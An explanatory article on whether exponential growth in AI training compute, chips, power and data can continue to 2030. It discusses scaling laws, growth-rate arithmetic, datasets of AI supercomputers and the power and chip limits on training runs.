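# Can exponential growth in AI inputs continue, and how are AI trends extrapolated?

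## What are the inputs to AI, and what does exponential growth in them mean?

Frontier AI systems, the most capable of their day, are large neural networks that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train on large amounts of text, code and images. For more than a decade, developers have put exponentially more computing power into these systems, and have used more money and electricity to supply it. Forecasters extend these trends, along with trends in what the systems can do, to estimate how capable AI will be by 2030 or later. Their estimates depend on how long the inputs can keep growing at this pace and how closely AI's capabilities track that growth, and experts disagree about both.

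### The inputs and how they combine

Money pays for chips, the electricity to run them, and researchers' time. Researchers devise the algorithms (the model's design and training method) and gather or generate the data. Chips and electricity provide computing power, or compute, which is measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Our World in Data's *Hardware and energy cost to train notable AI systems* defines a FLOP as a single arithmetic calculation, such as an addition.

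Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train one model. The largest training runs have probably used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI's inputs, estimates that if everyone on Earth did one calculation a second, training a frontier model would take about 400 million years.

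Developers seldom publish the figure, so outsiders work it out. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues give the usual formula:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × duration

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that it reaches in practice. It is typically 30–50% in large runs, because chips spend time waiting for memory and for the network. Epoch AI's *Estimation* calculates the compute used to train ImageGPT, an OpenAI image model from 2020. OpenAI reported about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100, which has a peak speed of 125 trillion operations per second. Multiplying these two figures by 86,400 seconds per day and an assumed utilisation of 30% gives 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

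The electricity that AI needs can be estimated from the number of chips. An Nvidia H100, the standard unit for adding up different hardware (the "H100-equivalent"), draws 700 watts. Epoch AI multiplies this by 1.82 to account for the rest of the server and by 1.08 for cooling and other building overheads. The total is about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, so a one-gigawatt data centre could run roughly 730,000 H100s.

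Training an AI model takes computing power, electricity and money. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took 246 million H100-hours, equivalent to 100,000 H100 chips running for a little over 100 days. The run used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity and cost $490 million. These figures cover only the final model. Companies use many times as much compute on experiments and on models they never release. They also need inference compute, the computing power that runs a trained model for its users.

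The training compute of a standard language model can also be estimated as 6 × parameters × tokens, where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the word fragments it trains on. If a developer enlarges the model and the dataset by the same factor, a hundredfold increase in compute needs only ten times the data. This is one reason Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* treats compute as a tighter constraint than data.

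Better algorithms let a developer reach the same performance with less compute. Researchers fold this gain into a single quantity:

effective compute = training compute × gain in efficiency from algorithmic progress

If a new method needs a third of the compute that an older one needed, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP with the new method is equivalent to a run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP with the old one. This definition is convenient, but Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes some difficulties with it. Much of what the field calls algorithmic progress may come from better data. The gain can also depend on the size of the run. In one set of experiments, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. A single multiplier cannot capture that difference, and some of the progress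 credited to new ideas may also depend on growth in compute.

### Why the inputs matter: scaling laws

Developers kept enlarging their training runs because the results were predictable. A language model first learns to predict text, and its pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found that this loss falls smoothly as compute, data and model size grow, a pattern known as a scaling law. In their fit, loss was proportional to compute to the power −0.05, so each doubling of compute lowered it by about 3.4%.

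Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. They wrote the loss as a floor plus two terms that shrink, one as the model gets bigger and the other as the data does. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the fitting procedure had stopped too early, and re-estimated the formula from data they read off a published graph:

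L = 1.817 + 482 / N^0.3478 + 2085 / D^0.3658

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The second row below is Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their result. The other rows apply the same formula to hypothetical models, and the last two are well beyond the range of the runs used to fit it.

| Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Predicted loss | Loss above the floor |
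|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 5.9 × 10²¹ | 2.173 | 0.356 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.974 | 0.157 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 1.886 | 0.069 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁷ | 1.848 | 0.030 |

Each hundredfold increase in compute removes a little over half of the loss that remains above the floor. The absolute improvement shrinks each time, from 0.20 to 0.09 to 0.04. To cut the remaining loss by the same fraction every year, a developer has to grow its compute exponentially, multiplying it by the same factor every year.

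Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) points out that in the results of Kaplan and colleagues, halving the loss took about a million times the compute, which would look like failure in most fields. The essay also acknowledges that a model's practical value may rise much faster than its loss falls. But practical value may also rise more slowly. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, the model's technical gains were in line with scaling laws. Scaling laws are regularities observed over a certain range, and nothing guarantees that they hold outside it.

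### Growth rates, doubling times and logarithmic axes

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor over equal periods. Its doubling time is another way to state that factor. A quantity that grows 4× a year doubles twice a year, or once every 6 months. One that doubles every 3.6 months doubles about 3.3 times a year, so it grows by a factor of 2^3.3, or about 10×, a year. In general, the doubling time in months is 12 × log 2 / log g, where g is the growth factor per year.

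| Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 20.5 months | 7.6× |
| 2× | 12 months | 32× |
| 2.5× | 9.1 months | 98× |
| 3.3× | 7.0 months | 390× |
| 4× | 6 months | 1,024× |
| 5× | 5.2 months | 3,125× |
| 10× | 3.6 months | 100,000× |

Growth rates are given as yearly multiples or as doubling times, sometimes both on the same page. For example, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* describes the computing power of newly sold AI chips as growing 2.5× a year and as doubling every 9 months.

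When inputs multiply together, so do their growth factors. In *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) take compute per dollar to improve 1.5× a year, spending on hardware to grow 2.5× and algorithms to improve 3×. The product is 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold yearly rise in effective compute. If spending stopped growing and the other two factors stayed the same, effective compute would still grow 4.5× a year, doubling every 5.5 months instead of every 3.4. But algorithmic progress may itself need growing compute, so it might slow too.

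Graphs of such trends nearly always have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which 1, 10 and 100 are equally far apart. Exponential growth then appears as a straight line whose slope is the growth rate, and a change in that rate appears as a bend. If a quantity doubles every 6 months, getting today's level wrong by a factor of two moves any predicted date by only 6 months. A small error in the slope matters more because it compounds. Growth of 5× a year instead of 4× leads to a level about three times as high after five years.

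Scaling-law graphs usually have logarithmic scales on both axes, so a straight line represents a power law. A gentle downward slope can represent the very large increases in inputs needed to reduce loss, as in the loss table above.

### Three shapes of curve

No physical quantity grows exponentially forever. The usual alternative is the logistic curve, an S-shaped curve whose growth rate falls in proportion to the distance left to a ceiling. The growth rate is still 90% of its initial value when the quantity reaches a tenth of the ceiling, and 50% when it reaches half. In superexponential growth, the growth rate rises, so the doubling time gets shorter.

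All three curves in the next table start at 1. The exponential doubles every year. The logistic curve grows at almost the same rate at first but has a ceiling of 1,000. On the superexponential curve, the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before.

| Year | Exponential | Logistic | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.3 |
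| 4 | 16 | 15.8 | 28.8 |
| 5 | 32 | 31.0 | 95.6 |
| 6 | 64 | 60.2 | 415 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 39,700 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | no finite value |

After five years and a 31-fold rise, the logistic curve is only 3% below the exponential, and measurements of AI are rarely precise enough to detect that gap. The early data also couldn't show where the ceiling is, because raising it from 1,000 to 10,000 would only change the value in year 5 from 31.0 to 31.9. A good exponential fit is therefore weak evidence against a coming slowdown, and knowing that a slowdown must come some day doesn't help predict when.

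The superexponential column breaks down at year 10 because the doublings take 1 year, 0.9 years, 0.81 years and so on, and infinitely many of them add up to ten years. Mathematicians call this kind of curve hyperbolic. Other superexponential curves accelerate without ever reaching infinity. Genewein and colleagues discuss hyperbolic growth because AI systems that speed up AI research could in principle produce it, but they expect that in any finite system frictions would slow growth long before it approached infinity, producing an S-shaped curve.

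*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on the writer Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, discusses how to predict when a trend will level off. The airspeed record levelled off at about 3,500 km/h, but solar installations kept growing while forecasters predicted a levelling-off year after year. The essay recommends modelling whatever produces the trend, and using a rule of thumb only in true ignorance. The rule is to expect the trend to last about as long again as it has lasted so far. Counting from 2019, that would give AI scaling a median of seven more years and a 22% chance (1 − 7/9) of ending within two. Forecasters are not that ignorant about AI's inputs, because they can track chip factories, power stations and company revenues. A forecast based on those data should beat the rule of thumb.

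### From inputs to capability

Forecasting AI takes two steps. The first is to project the inputs, such as how much compute there will be by a given date. Genewein and colleagues consider this step more tractable because compute has grown fairly steadily for a decade or longer. The second is to project capability, which forecasters do in two ways.

Some extrapolations extend a measure of capability through time and leave out the inputs. The best-known example uses the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete at a stated success rate. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) takes the same approach, fitting several curves, including a straight line and a hyperbola, to four measures of capability and comparing how well each curve predicts data left out of the fit.

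Other forecasts derive capability from the inputs. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* is one of these, despite its name. It combines projected investment with hardware prices to get the FLOP available in each year, adjusts for algorithmic progress to get effective FLOP, and compares the result with an estimate of the amount required for an AI system that could transform the economy. It then gives a probability for each year. The weak point is the conversion from compute to ability. Average performance over many tasks tends to rise smoothly with scale, but individual skills can appear abruptly, and a fall in pretraining loss does not correspond to any particular job that a model can now do.

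Direct extrapolation avoids that conversion but still depends on the inputs. AI systems improve over time because people add compute, data and research. Past capability trends come from years when these inputs were growing exponentially, so extending a trend to 2030 assumes that the inputs, or something that makes up for them, will keep growing.

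## How fast are the inputs growing, and how is supercomputer growth projected?

Since 2020, the compute used in frontier training runs has grown about 5× a year. The supply of computing power has grown more slowly, at roughly 2.5× to 3.3× a year depending on what one counts. Developers have made up the difference by training for longer and using a larger share of the world's chips, but both have limits.

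### Training compute

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models grows about 5× a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 4× to 6×. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) uses an older estimate by Sevilla and Roldan of 4.2× a year for the largest models of 2018 to 2024, with an interval of 3.6× to 4.9×. The intervals overlap, so the higher figure is not good evidence that growth has sped up.

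Any such estimate needs a rule for which models count as frontier. A common rule is to include a model if its training run was among the ten largest known when it was released. If a developer publishes neither a model's training compute nor its size, estimators have to use the formula from the previous section with reported chip counts, a typical utilisation and a duration based on similar runs.

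Errors in these guesses have a limited effect on the estimated growth rate because the trend is so steep. If growth is 5× per year for five years and the estimate for the newest model is wrong by a factor of three, a rate calculated from only the first and last models would be 4.0× or 6.2× per year. A regression over many models averages out some of this error, but it can't remove an error that affects all the recent models in the same direction, such as a wrong assumption about how much of a cluster developers use.

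A bigger problem is that the data are old. The largest run Epoch AI has estimated is Grok 4, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) acknowledges that data on closed frontier models are limited after early 2025. If compute has kept growing 5× a year, the largest runs would have reached about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026.

The hardware for a run of that size probably exists. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected xAI's Colossus 2 data centre to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents the following month. At 40% utilisation, a site of that size could perform about 4 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days using 16-bit arithmetic, which is common in AI training, or twice as many using the faster 8-bit format. A developer could therefore have kept to the trend, but these figures don't show that one did.

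### The 2025 dataset of AI supercomputers

Supercomputers are easier to observe than training runs because they need buildings, permits and power lines. Pilz and colleagues assembled the first large public dataset of AI supercomputers. They define an AI supercomputer as a system on one contiguous campus that uses chips suited to AI and has at least 1% of the performance of the leading system at the time.

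To find AI supercomputers, the researchers ran automated Google searches for terms such as "AI supercomputer" and "H100 cluster" in consecutive 12-day windows from 2019 onwards. A language model extracted names and chip counts from more than 20,000 websites, which left about 2,500 possible systems to check by hand. The researchers also added entries from the Top500 list of supercomputers, Epoch AI's database of AI models and Chinese-language searches.

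The initial list had 825 entries. Filtering removed 99 that did not meet the definition, 92 possible duplicates, 36 that might not be single clusters, 15 uncertain ones and 113 that were only planned. Of the remaining 470, 389 began operating in 2019 or later.

Pilz and colleagues estimate that their dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Coverage is also uneven. The dataset includes 43% of Meta's capacity but none of Apple's, and 20–37% of all H100s but less than 4% of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Low coverage wouldn't distort the growth rate if it stayed the same over time and across system sizes, but it would if companies became more secretive or if the missing systems included some of the largest. Of the 25 largest training runs known at the time, they could match about half to a supercomputer in the dataset.

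### The fitted growth rates

The regressions use the 57 systems that ranked in the world's top ten by 16-bit performance when they started operating between January 2019 and March 2025. Pilz and colleagues fitted an exponential trend to each quantity by starting date. Performance grew 2.5× a year, doubling every 9 months. The number of chips per system and the performance per chip each grew 1.6× a year, which together roughly account for the growth in performance. Hardware cost grew 1.9× a year and power 2.0×.

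The cost and power figures are mostly modelled. For 85% of systems, Pilz and colleagues calculated peak power as the chips' rated power, times 2.03 for the rest of the hardware, times a factor for cooling and power conversion. For xAI's first Colossus, this is 200,000 chips × 700 watts × 2.03 × 1.10, or about 313 megawatts. Where owners had also reported a figure, the calculated and reported values agreed well, with a correlation of 0.97. Hardware cost is less certain because buyers negotiate discounts in private, and they expect their cost estimates to be within a factor of three of the true values.

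The growth rate also depends on the starting year. In 2019 the leading system was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, which was far more powerful than most systems that entered the top ten soon after. In March 2025 Colossus had 57 times Summit's performance. The leading system's performance therefore grew only about 2× a year from June 2019, compared with 2.5× for the top-ten entrants. Pilz and colleagues found several systems from 2017 and 2018 that were also well above the later trend. These were built mainly for scientific research, so there is a case for leaving them out of a trend in commercial AI, but excluding them raises the estimated growth rate.

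Companies' systems grew 2.7× a year, while those of governments and universities grew 1.9×. The company figure rises to 3.0× if each system is measured in its fastest number format rather than always in 16-bit. Training runs have also lengthened by 1.4× a year. Multiplying 3.0 by 1.4 gives growth of 4.2× a year, which matches the older estimate for training compute.

Training runs can't keep getting longer indefinitely. If they keep lengthening at that rate, the largest would last about 16 months in 2030, and by then a developer would do better to start later with newer chips and methods. If runs stopped lengthening, supercomputers would have to grow 4–5× a year to keep training compute on its trend. There is some spare capacity, since the largest company systems have consistently had about ten times the performance that the largest known training runs required.

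### The projection to 2030

Pilz and colleagues projected supercomputer growth by starting with Colossus, the leading system of March 2025, and multiplying each of its properties by that property's fitted yearly growth rate. Colossus had 200,000 chips, an estimated hardware cost of $7 billion and a power requirement of 300 megawatts. At the fitted rate, power doubles every year, so the projected requirement is 0.6 gigawatts after one year and 9.6 gigawatts after five.

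The same calculation applies to the other quantities, with different doubling times. In five years, performance doubles 6.6 times, hardware cost 4.6 times and the number of chips 3.4 times. The table gives the results, and its last column uses the two ends of the growth rate's 90% interval instead of the central rate.

| | March 2025 | Growth per year | Doubling time | After 5 years | After 5¼ years | Range after 5 years |
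|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance (16-bit FLOP/s) | 2.0 × 10²⁰ | 2.5× | 9.1 months | 1.9 × 10²² | 2.4 × 10²² | 1.6–2.8 × 10²² |
| Chips | 200,000 | 1.6× | 17.7 months | 2.1 million | 2.4 million | 1.5–3.8 million |
| Hardware cost | $7 billion | 1.9× | 13.0 months | $173 billion | $203 billion | $132–286 billion |
| Power | 300 MW | 2.0× | 12 months | 9.6 GW | 11.4 GW | 3.1–15.5 GW |

The published projection for June 2030 is 2 × 10²² FLOP/s, 2 million chips, $200 billion and 9 gigawatts. Apart from rounding, these figures match the five-year column, although June 2030 is five and a quarter years after March 2025. The published table counts its first step, from March 2025 to June 2026, as one year. Correcting this would raise the projected performance by about a quarter, which is small compared with the other uncertainties.

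Power has the widest range and is the only quantity for which the fits are inconsistent. Pilz and colleagues found that performance per watt improved 1.34× a year. At that rate, performance growth of 2.5× a year would require only 1.87× more power each year, reaching 6.8 gigawatts in 2030 rather than the projected 9. The 9-gigawatt figure is therefore less certain than it seems, though it has drawn the most attention because Pilz and colleagues expected power to be the main constraint.

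The projection also depends on its starting point. In June 2024, the leading system in the dataset was a Meta cluster with about 24,600 H100s, which had an eighth of the performance Colossus had nine months later. Growth of 2.5× a year from that cluster gives 6 million H100-equivalents in June 2030, compared with 20 million in the published projection. A projection that starts from a system that has just jumped ahead of its rivals includes that lead in every later year. The difference here equals about 15 months of growth at the fitted rate.

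Pilz and colleagues call their approach simplistic and suited only to rough estimates. It leaves out chip production, finance and the power grid, so it can't predict a slowdown in growth.

### The largest sites so far

By late 2026, the largest sites were above the 2025 trend line. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre had doubled every 7 months since August 2024, a rate of 3.3× a year. The next table compares that record with a line that starts at Colossus's 200,000 H100-equivalents in mid-March 2025 and rises 2.5× a year. The dates and capacities in the last four rows are Epoch AI's projections from June 2026.

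| Date | 2025 trend line (H100-equivalents) | Record site | Capacity (H100-equivalents) | Ratio to line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 260,000 | Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 300,000 | 1.2 |
| December 2025 | 410,000 | Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 470,000 | 1.2 |
| May 2026 | 600,000 | Meta Prometheus | 760,000 | 1.3 |
| July 2026 | 660,000 | Colossus 2 | 1.1 million | 1.7 |
| September 2027 | 2.0 million | Colossus 2 | 1.1 million | 0.6 |
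| November 2027 | 2.3 million | QTS Cedar Rapids | 3.5 million | 1.5 |
| January 2028 | 2.6 million | Meta Hyperion | 3.7 million | 1.4 |

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* still listed Colossus 2 as the world's largest in November 2026. If it stays at 1.1 million, the trend line will overtake it in early 2027, and the record will be below trend for most of that year until the next group of sites opens. Because records rise in steps, one or two of them are weak evidence of the underlying growth rate. An observer in September 2027 could easily conclude that the trend had ended, and an observer in January 2028 that it had recovered.

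The 7-month doubling time is uncertain because it comes from about ten record-setting points over less than two years. Epoch AI reran the fit 1,000 times with random errors added to capacities and dates, and the middle 90% of results ranged from 2.3× to 5.1× growth a year. That range includes the 2.5× estimate from Pilz and colleagues, so although the largest sites have been ahead of the projected level, it isn't clear that the growth rate has changed. The two sources convert chips to H100-equivalents at different precisions, 16-bit for the 2025 projection and 8-bit for the 2026 record, but the conversions agree for any chip that, like the H100, is twice as fast at 8-bit as at 16-bit.

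Power and cost have also exceeded the projection, in at least one case by more than performance has. The New Carlisle campus in Indiana held the record in spring 2026 with about 700,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI estimates that it has 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and cost $35 billion. Extending the 2025 trend one year from Colossus gives 500,000 H100-equivalents, 600 megawatts and roughly $19 billion, including the building. New Carlisle exceeded the trend by 40% in performance and by about 80% in power and cost. It runs on Amazon's own chips and needs as much power per H100-equivalent as Colossus did, so it may not be typical. Epoch AI finds that power has doubled only every 10 months across all record holders since mid-2024, which implies that performance per watt has kept improving.

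### Why the published growth rates differ

Published estimates of growth in AI computing range from 2.3× to 5× a year, mostly because they measure different things. The table below lists the main estimates. The second row is from Pilz and colleagues, and the rest are from Epoch AI.

| Quantity | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | since 2020 | 5× | 5 months |
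| Performance of top-ten AI supercomputers | 2019 to March 2025 | 2.5× | 9 months |
| Computing capacity of the largest site | August 2024 to May 2026 | 3.3× | 7 months |
| Power capacity of the largest site | mid-2024 to September 2026 | 2.3× | 10 months |
| New capacity sold each quarter | since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months |
| World stock of AI compute | 2025 | 3× | 8 months |
| OpenAI's total compute | 2023 to 2025 | 4× | 6 months |
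| Capacity for agentic inference | one year to 2026 | 4.6× | 5 months |

The computing power of the largest single site can grow faster than the world total for a long time, because it depends on how far companies concentrate their chips. The largest site of May 2026, with 760,000 H100-equivalents, held less than 4% of all the AI compute sold by the end of 2025. The ranking of sites also depends on how campuses are grouped. *Data Centers 2026* ranks two Google clusters at the top of one list of the largest campuses because the list counts several neighbouring Google campuses in Nebraska and Iowa as one site, and several in Ohio as another. Epoch AI counts them separately. Google can train a model across more than one campus, so the grouped figure may be closer to what a developer can use. But Epoch AI notes that operators often divide a single data centre among many jobs and users.

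Estimates of worldwide capacity are based on sales. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the capacity sold each quarter had grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, down from about 6× in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 went on sale in volume after the release of ChatGPT. In January, Epoch AI had estimated a rate of 3.3× (90% interval 2.7× to 4.1×) for the period since 2022. The newer estimate is lower mainly because it starts later and leaves out the surge of 2023. Epoch AI also saw some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they were not statistically significant and may only reflect the wait for Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

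Sales are a flow, and the total number of chips in the world is a stock. After sales surge, the stock grows faster than the flow for some time. Suppose companies sell 1 unit of compute in the first year, 6 in the second, and 2.5 times as much each year after that (15, then 37.5). The stock goes from 1 to 7, 22 and 59.5, growing by factors of 7, 3.1 and 2.7. It takes several years to settle at 2.5×. Epoch AI found the same pattern in real data for 2025, when the stock tripled while new capacity grew 2.7×. The stock's growth is therefore likely to slow towards 2.5× even if sales growth does not slow any further.

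Figures for a single supplier are much noisier. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which makes TPUs with Google, doubled its TPU shipments between the second and third quarters of 2026, measured in computing power. It shipped about 800,000 chips, equivalent to 2 million H100s. The number of chips rose by about 65%, and the rest of the increase came from a switch to a more powerful model. Doubling every quarter would mean an implausible 16-fold growth in a year. Still, the shipment equals a tenth of all the AI compute sold by the end of 2025, which makes a sharp slowdown in total sales less likely for that quarter.

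All these figures add up the chips' peak arithmetic speed. This works fairly well for training, where arithmetic is usually the bottleneck. When a model generates text for users, each chip must repeatedly read the model's parameters from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. Epoch AI's *AI chips* describes an Inference Performance Index, released in November 2026, that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. By this measure, the world's capacity for agentic inference, in which models work through long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6× in a year, while peak 8-bit computing power grew 2.6×. New chips had become about 1.8 times as useful for this work as their arithmetic speed suggests. The higher figure is the right one for estimating how many AI agents the world can run, but it would overstate growth in the compute available for training.

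Announced capacity exceeds operating capacity because companies announce a site at its full planned size and open it in stages. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had about 130,000 H100-equivalents in September 2025, 250,000 in December and 510,000 in May 2026, and Epoch AI expected it to reach a million in November 2026. Planned sites are more likely to open late than early. Chips also take time to install after they are bought. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that 16 million of them were running if installation takes one quarter, or 12 million if it takes two. A constant delay reduces operating capacity without changing its growth rate, but a lengthening delay would slow that growth even while sales remained strong.

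### The frontier labs' share of world compute

Frontier training compute has grown faster than the world's supply of chips partly because the leading labs started with a small share of that supply. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. With the frontier labs inside Google and Meta included, the total was probably still below half. The rest went to smaller developers, cloud customers and other uses, such as selecting posts and advertisements on social media.

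The evidence is best for OpenAI, which disclosed data-centre power of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. Allowing for better chips, Epoch AI converts this to about 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents, which is growth of around 4× a year. Figures for Anthropic and for the labs within Google and Meta depend more on leaked documents and guesses about how the parent companies divide their chips.

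If a lab's stock of chips grows 4× a year while the world's grows 3×, the lab's share rises by a third annually. At that rate, OpenAI and Anthropic would go from a combined 20% to 40% in about two and a half years and 84% in five, and would hold all the world's chips in under six. If the world's stock grows only 2.5× a year, as recent sales suggest it eventually will, they would hold them all in less than three and a half years. In practice the limit would come sooner, because Google, Meta and others will not give up all their chips.

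Once the share stops rising, the labs can grow only as fast as the world's supply. To keep growing 4× a year, they would need the whole industry to more than double its capital spending every year, from a base that Epoch AI puts at perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. This limit was not yet visible in November 2026, when Epoch AI estimated that compute spending was rising 4× a year at Anthropic and 3× at OpenAI.

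The same applies to the largest training run within each lab. A developer can give it a larger share of the lab's compute or run it for longer, but either change raises growth only until it reaches its limit. If these shares and training times all stopped rising, training compute would grow 2.5× to 3× a year, in line with the chip supply, instead of 5×. After five years, the largest run would be 13 to 32 times smaller than the current trend implies.

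## Can chips, power and data supply keep up until 2030?

The supply of chips, power and data can probably support a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, 400 times the size of Grok 4's. Training compute would still be growing more slowly than the recent 5× a year. If that rate continued from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025, the largest run would reach 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP in July 2030, and it is hard to see where the electricity for that would come from.

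The estimate of 2 × 10²⁹ comes from *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, which Epoch AI published in August 2024. The report examines whether training compute could keep growing 4× a year, the trend Epoch had measured at the time. It focuses on technical feasibility and mostly leaves aside whether anyone would pay for that growth.

### Four limits on a training run

Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that each of four limits would allow in 2030. Three of the limits are the supplies of power, chips and data. The fourth, the "latency wall", limits speed because some calculations in a training run have to happen one after another.

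| Limit | Quantity available for one run | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power, on a single campus | 1–5 GW | 1 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power, across several US sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency wall | up to nine months of training time | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² |

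A run needs all of these at once, so the scarcest one limits its size. The researchers gave each uncertain quantity a probability distribution and treated some of them as correlated. For example, they assumed that power supply would tend to grow faster in scenarios where chip production did. The combined estimate was 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, well below the central estimate of 9 × 10²⁹ for chips alone, because power was the tighter limit.

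The largest training runs of mid-2024 used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and growth of 4× a year from there would have led to the same figure, 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Epoch AI therefore concluded that the trend could continue until 2030. But Grok 4 used more compute than that trend implied, so growth of only 3× a year from Grok 4 is enough to reach the same figure by the end of 2030. Even if the 2024 study is right, it doesn't show that growth of 5× a year can last until then.

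### Electric power

To estimate how much power a run in 2030 would need, Epoch AI started with Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained in 2024 with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta used 16,000 H100s, which need about 27 megawatts at 1,700 watts each, including cooling and other equipment. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be 5,000 times as large. Epoch AI expected that chips would be 4 times as efficient by 2030, that switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic would halve the power needed, and that runs would last 3 times as long. Together, these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama 3.1 405B, or 6 gigawatts.

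The researchers assumed that US data-centre capacity would grow 15% a year, from 40 gigawatts in 2024 to 90 in 2030. Other uses would take 60 gigawatts and leave 30 for AI. If the largest company had a third of that and put 80% of its share into one training run, the run would have 8 gigawatts.

Both estimates in this calculation depend heavily on their assumptions. The 30 gigawatts left for AI is the difference between two larger numbers, so it would be 11 gigawatts if total capacity grew 10% a year and 59 if it grew 20%. If training runs did not get longer, the same run would need 17 gigawatts instead of 6. In *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, Epoch AI does not expect runs to get much longer.

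*AI in 2030* extrapolates the trend in power demand. The largest training runs used more than 100 megawatts in 2025, and their power demand had been growing 2.1× a year. At that rate they would need about 10 gigawatts by 2030, for a run of roughly 10²⁹ FLOP.

EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper that the US electricity industry's research institute produced with Epoch AI, breaks the trend into parts:

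growth in power = growth in training compute ÷ (growth in run length × growth in energy efficiency)

The paper assumes that training compute grows 4.2× a year, run length 1.1× to 1.2×, and efficiency 1.33× to 1.52×, so the power needed grows about 2.6× a year (range 2.2× to 2.9×). Starting from 100 megawatts in early 2025, the largest runs would need 1–2 gigawatts by 2028 and 4–16 gigawatts by 2030.

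These three estimates agree fairly well, but all of them draw on Epoch AI's data, so they don't confirm one another. The two from 2025 also describe demand more than supply. EPRI does not model whether utilities could deliver the power, and it says it is unclear whether a 10-gigawatt training run will be feasible by 2030. It expects total US power capacity for AI to rise from 5 gigawatts in 2025 to more than 50 in 2030, well above the 30 gigawatts in the 2024 study. But by the 2024 study's conversion, a training run of 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP would need 48 gigawatts, nearly all of the capacity EPRI expects.

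So far, the largest data centers have been built before training runs were expected to need them. Amazon's New Carlisle campus had 1.1 gigawatts of capacity by spring 2026, about as much as EPRI expected the largest single training run to need in 2028. One run may not use the whole campus, however.

People who doubt that power supply can keep up point to delays in expanding the grid. According to Epoch AI's 2024 figures, a transmission line takes about ten years to complete in the United States, a new power plant waits about five years for a grid connection, and a transformer can take two years to arrive. With these delays, a developer that depends on the grid can't double its power every year.

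The usual reply is that developers can generate their own power. Gas and solar plants take less than two years to build, and power is cheap compared with chips. A gas plant without carbon capture costs about $900 per kilowatt, while the H100s that use a kilowatt cost about $17,000. Epoch AI estimated that paying for all its own power plants, with carbon capture, would add only 20% to a developer's hardware costs, rising to 40% by 2030. The United States has built on this scale before, adding a net 250 gigawatts of gas capacity between 2000 and 2010. xAI has already generated its own power, running gas generators at Colossus while it waited for a full grid connection, according to EPRI. By December 2025 Epoch AI had become more optimistic, and a newsletter listed in its *AI energy use* argued that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think.

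This reply is convincing on cost but less so on speed. *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* (Albergotti, 2026) reported in April 2026 that several frontier labs feared they had not secured enough energy, chips or data-centre leases. Those labs had plenty of money but had trouble finding more of these to buy.

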